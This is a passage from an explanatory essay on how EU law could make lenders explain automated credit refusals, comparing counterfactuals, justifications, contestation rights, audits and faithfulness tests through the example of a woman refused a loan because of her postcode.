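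Under his proposal, the bank might write that repayments would cost the woman €320 a month, that her rent and existing debts take €2,000 of her €2,400 income, and that it doesn't lend to people who would have less than €150 left. She could check every figure and see that she would have €80 left. The bank would also have to satisfy Article 18(3) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to rely on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. Under that wording, the bank would struggle to justify using a postcode.

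A duty to justify therefore raises the question of whether the bank may use a factor at all, which an attribution score can't answer. People who receive such decisions want to know this too. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) points out that people ask why an outcome is right as well as how the system produced it.

But the bank's letter about income already gives a respectable reason that isn't the real one. A bank that only has to justify its refusals can use any model it likes and find a lawful argument afterwards. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications. He admits these might only seem convincing, and wants to add a layer of logical rules. Such rules could ensure the argument is sound, but not that the bank acted on it.

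His comparison with judges also leaves out that their reasons matter because both parties can read the judgment and a higher court can overturn it if the reasons are bad. To test the bank's reasons, someone would have to apply the €150 rule to its other customers. If the bank lent to people across town who would have had only €80 left, the rule didn't decide her case. Someone could run this test without looking inside the model, but they would need other customers' files, which the woman doesn't have.

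### Evidence for a challenge

Others value an explanation mainly because it helps people contest a decision. Metikoš's *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in courts, says contesting matters because it corrects errors and respects the dignity of the people involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale with the point that even an accurate attribution score isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

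Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a refusal by its own standards. They find that the usual explanation tools don't provide it. Suppose the woman learns that someone across town with an otherwise identical file got the loan. If the two should get the same answer, the bank has made a mistake, but the mistake may have been to approve the other applicant. They prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, which lists conditions under which the model's decision would almost always stay the same. When the output of these tools conflicts with sound common sense, it shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's file, and most models make errors somewhere.

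Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination, which they accept as a separate ground for contesting a decision. If most people in the woman's neighborhood belong to a minority, the postcode may help her contest the decision even if 0.14 was a good estimate. A counterfactual that is weak evidence that she would have repaid can therefore still be strong evidence that the bank treated her unlawfully.

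To show that she would have repaid, she could correct a mistake in her file and show that the model approves the corrected version. She could also submit a fact the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Finally, she could ask the bank to train other models.

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Say the bank trains 20 networks that predict defaults equally well, and 13 refuse her while 7 approve her. If her file warrants a loan, 13 networks are wrong, and if it doesn't, 7 are wrong. A network chosen arbitrarily from this group therefore has at least a 35% chance of having misjudged her:

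$$P(\text{wrong}) \geq \min\{P(\text{approve}),\, P(\text{refuse})\} = \min\{0.35,\, 0.65\}$$

The bound depends on her data being correct and on the bank having no good reason to prefer the network it used. It is also uninformative if all 20 networks refuse her, which may well happen if they all learned from the same records to penalize her postcode.

Huang and Grote would let applicants put a limited number of their own what-if questions to the model. With five questions, the woman could ask about a higher income, see the risk fall only to 0.13, and then ask about another postcode. But she would have to think of the postcode herself, and Huang and Grote acknowledge that contesting a decision puts the burden of finding the error on the applicant.

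Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans may already have rights to all this evidence, because the GDPR lets people express their view and "explanation" can include what-if access. This reading goes further than the ruling in CK's case, where the judges only suggested a counterfactual explanation. It would also be expensive for lenders, who would have to train extra models and answer everyone who submitted new facts. The researchers reply that lenders who can't support a challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

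An applicant who accepts the refusal wants to know what to change before she applies again. Huang and Grote call this recourse. Freiesleben and colleagues report that researchers have studied recourse much more than contesting decisions, partly because lenders have little incentive to give applicants evidence to use against them.

### Checking the whole system

Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which, as Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* summarizes it, people get an illusion of control instead of practical remedies against harmful uses of their data. According to Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, they are among the scholars who would rely more on impact assessments before a system goes into use, outside audits, and safeguards throughout its life. This would move the work from individuals to experts and remove the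 need for a tailored explanation of every decision.

An auditor could find the postcode pattern in the bank's decisions even if the woman never complained. The bank would have to show that its model is sound, whereas a person who contests a decision has to show that the decision is wrong. Huang and Grote compare this with public trust in science, where experts test the results and everyone else needs to know that competent people have tested them.

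The weakness of an audit is that it judges a model by its overall record. If an auditor finds that 97% of a bank's refusals were reasonable and the bank refuses 1,000 people a month, 30 people a month are still refused unreasonably and have no way to find out. Nannini also cites warnings that regulators may lack the expertise to examine complicated systems, and that their resources differ between countries.

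According to Nannini, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski reads the GDPR as combining both approaches, giving individuals meaningful information and giving regulators and outside experts deeper access. Neither approach can easily replace the other, because the remedies catch different faults. The table shows what each remedy could do for the woman if something else had gone wrong with her application.

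| What happened | Counterfactual in the letter | Justification | Means to contest | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model relied on her postcode | Reveals it if the bank reports that change | The bank can cite her income instead | She can find it if she tests her postcode | Likely to find it if many applicants are affected |
| Her file contained another woman's default | Reveals it only if the bank reports the effect of removing the default | Reveals it if the bank cites the default | She can correct her file | Unlikely to find one wrong file |
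| Her file was correct, but she would have repaid | Doesn't show it | Doesn't show it | She can submit new facts | Counts her in an error rate, if at all |
| She would have defaulted | Tells her what might change the decision | Tells her which rule she failed | Of little use | Of no direct use |

### What disclosure costs

Telling people how a model decides can help them trick it. Freiesleben and colleagues describe good recourse as a change that alters both the decision and the fact behind it. If the woman pays off a credit card, the model lowers its estimate of her risk, and she is in fact more likely to repay. Giving her sister's address would also lower the estimate, but it wouldn't make her more likely to repay. Disclosure is therefore riskier for a bank that relies on stand-ins such as postcodes than for one that relies on income and debts. That risk is as much a reason to change the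 model as to keep it secret.

For decades, American lenders have given applicants reasons for their decisions, and they still use scorecards, so that much disclosure can't have made scores useless. But the short reasons in their letters are hard to exploit. Exact thresholds would be easier to exploit, and the American experience doesn't show how many applicants would do so.

Answering what-if questions can also reveal the model. A scorecard that multiplies each of 20 facts by a weight and adds a constant has 21 unknown numbers. Anyone can calculate them all from the exact scores for one file and for 20 copies, each with a different fact changed. If every applicant may ask five questions, a broker with five clients can ask enough to do this. The bank's network is much harder to copy exactly, but a competitor might need only a good imitation. The bank could slow the copying by answering only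 "approve" or "refuse", but then the woman would not learn that more income lowered her risk by only 0.01.

Freiesleben and colleagues note that a bank could show an applicant the most similar real person who got a different decision, but that this raises privacy concerns. In a small town, "a 41-year-old widowed baker with two children got the loan" would identify a neighbor. Describing a made-up applicant instead avoids this problem but can't prove that the bank treated a real person differently. Metikoš warns that concerns about trade secrets, safety and integrity could also stop courts from explaining their AI systems, and wants courts to plan for contestation while they are developing a system.

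The last drawback is that a duty to explain can produce paperwork that explains nothing. According to Górski, banks tend to use explanations more to improve their models than to inform their customers. He also reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors in a system. A model that gives income half the weight overall may still refuse someone because of her credit history, and she could not learn that from the general weights. After the ruling in CK's case, disclosing only those weights should no longer be enough.

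### Who chooses the test?

Legal wording affects which methods researchers build. Counterfactual explanations came out of the debate over the GDPR, and Huang and Grote call them the standard way in machine learning research to help people understand decisions made about them. The judges in CK's case later suggested a similar kind of explanation.

The AI Act, however, demands "clear and meaningful" explanations without defining either word, so engineers have to choose what to measure. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert on the team sorted the Act's provisions into requirements. The team translated these into demands on an explanation's faithfulness, robustness and complexity, marked each demand as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranked explanation methods by them. Such a ranking is useful to developers, but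 courts don't have to accept the team's translation of the Act.

Even "faithfulness" can be defined in more than one way. According to *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025), it is usually measured by how often the explanation predicts the same outcome as the model. Suppose the bank explains its network with the rule "we refuse anyone who earns less than €2,500", and the rule matches the network's decision on 940 of 1,000 past applications. The rule scores 0.94 and correctly predicts the woman's refusal, but it also implies that she would have got the loan if she earned €3,400, which the engineer's rerun had disproved. The average can also hide differences between groups, so the paper lists equal faithfulness across groups as a separate requirement.

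Lawyers and engineers have begun to work on this together. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts what they expect from explanation methods and made recommendations on the content and presentation of explanations. Progress seems slow, though. According to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect law and explanation tools fails to do so.

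Legislators could settle more of this themselves by naming an explanation method. EU consumer law comes close when it requires online marketplaces to tell customers the main parameters behind a ranking and their "relative importance" (quoted in Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*). Attribution scores fit this wording much better than counterfactuals. A named method is easy to enforce but becomes outdated, as the American scorecard comparisons have.

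Lawmakers could also require only a result, such as that applicants understand the refusal and can challenge it. A regulator could show 100 applicants their letters and ask them what they would do next. The bank's false letter about income would do very well on this test because it is short and clear. If the regulator also required the letters to be useful and true for every applicant, it might in effect be requiring simple models, given what Günther and colleagues proved about complicated ones.

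Third, the law could prescribe a test of faithfulness and let companies choose their method of explanation. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) repeats Edwards and Veale's objection that data protection law guarantees little because it doesn't require faithful explanations. That reading of the GDPR is out of date since the ruling in CK's case, but no rule yet specifies how a company should prove that its explanation is faithful.

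The law could, for example, allow a bank to name a factor as the main reason only if changing it to a value typical of approved borrowers would lower the applicant's risk at least as much as changing any other factor. In the woman's case, a higher income lowers the risk by 0.01 and another postcode by 0.06, so the letter naming income as the main reason would break the rule. An authority could run the test itself without publishing the model.

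Legislators would still have to settle some details. Suppose an applicant's risk is 0.30, and a better income would lower it to 0.20, another postcode to 0.21, and both together to 0.09. Neither change alone would get him the loan, so a test that looked only at single changes would find no reason for the refusal. The rule would also have to define a typical borrower and, for a language model, say how to treat a word such as "irregular" that the model wrote itself. This approach seems the best of the three for the woman, because it is the only one under which the bank's letter about her income would fail despite being clear and using an approved tool.
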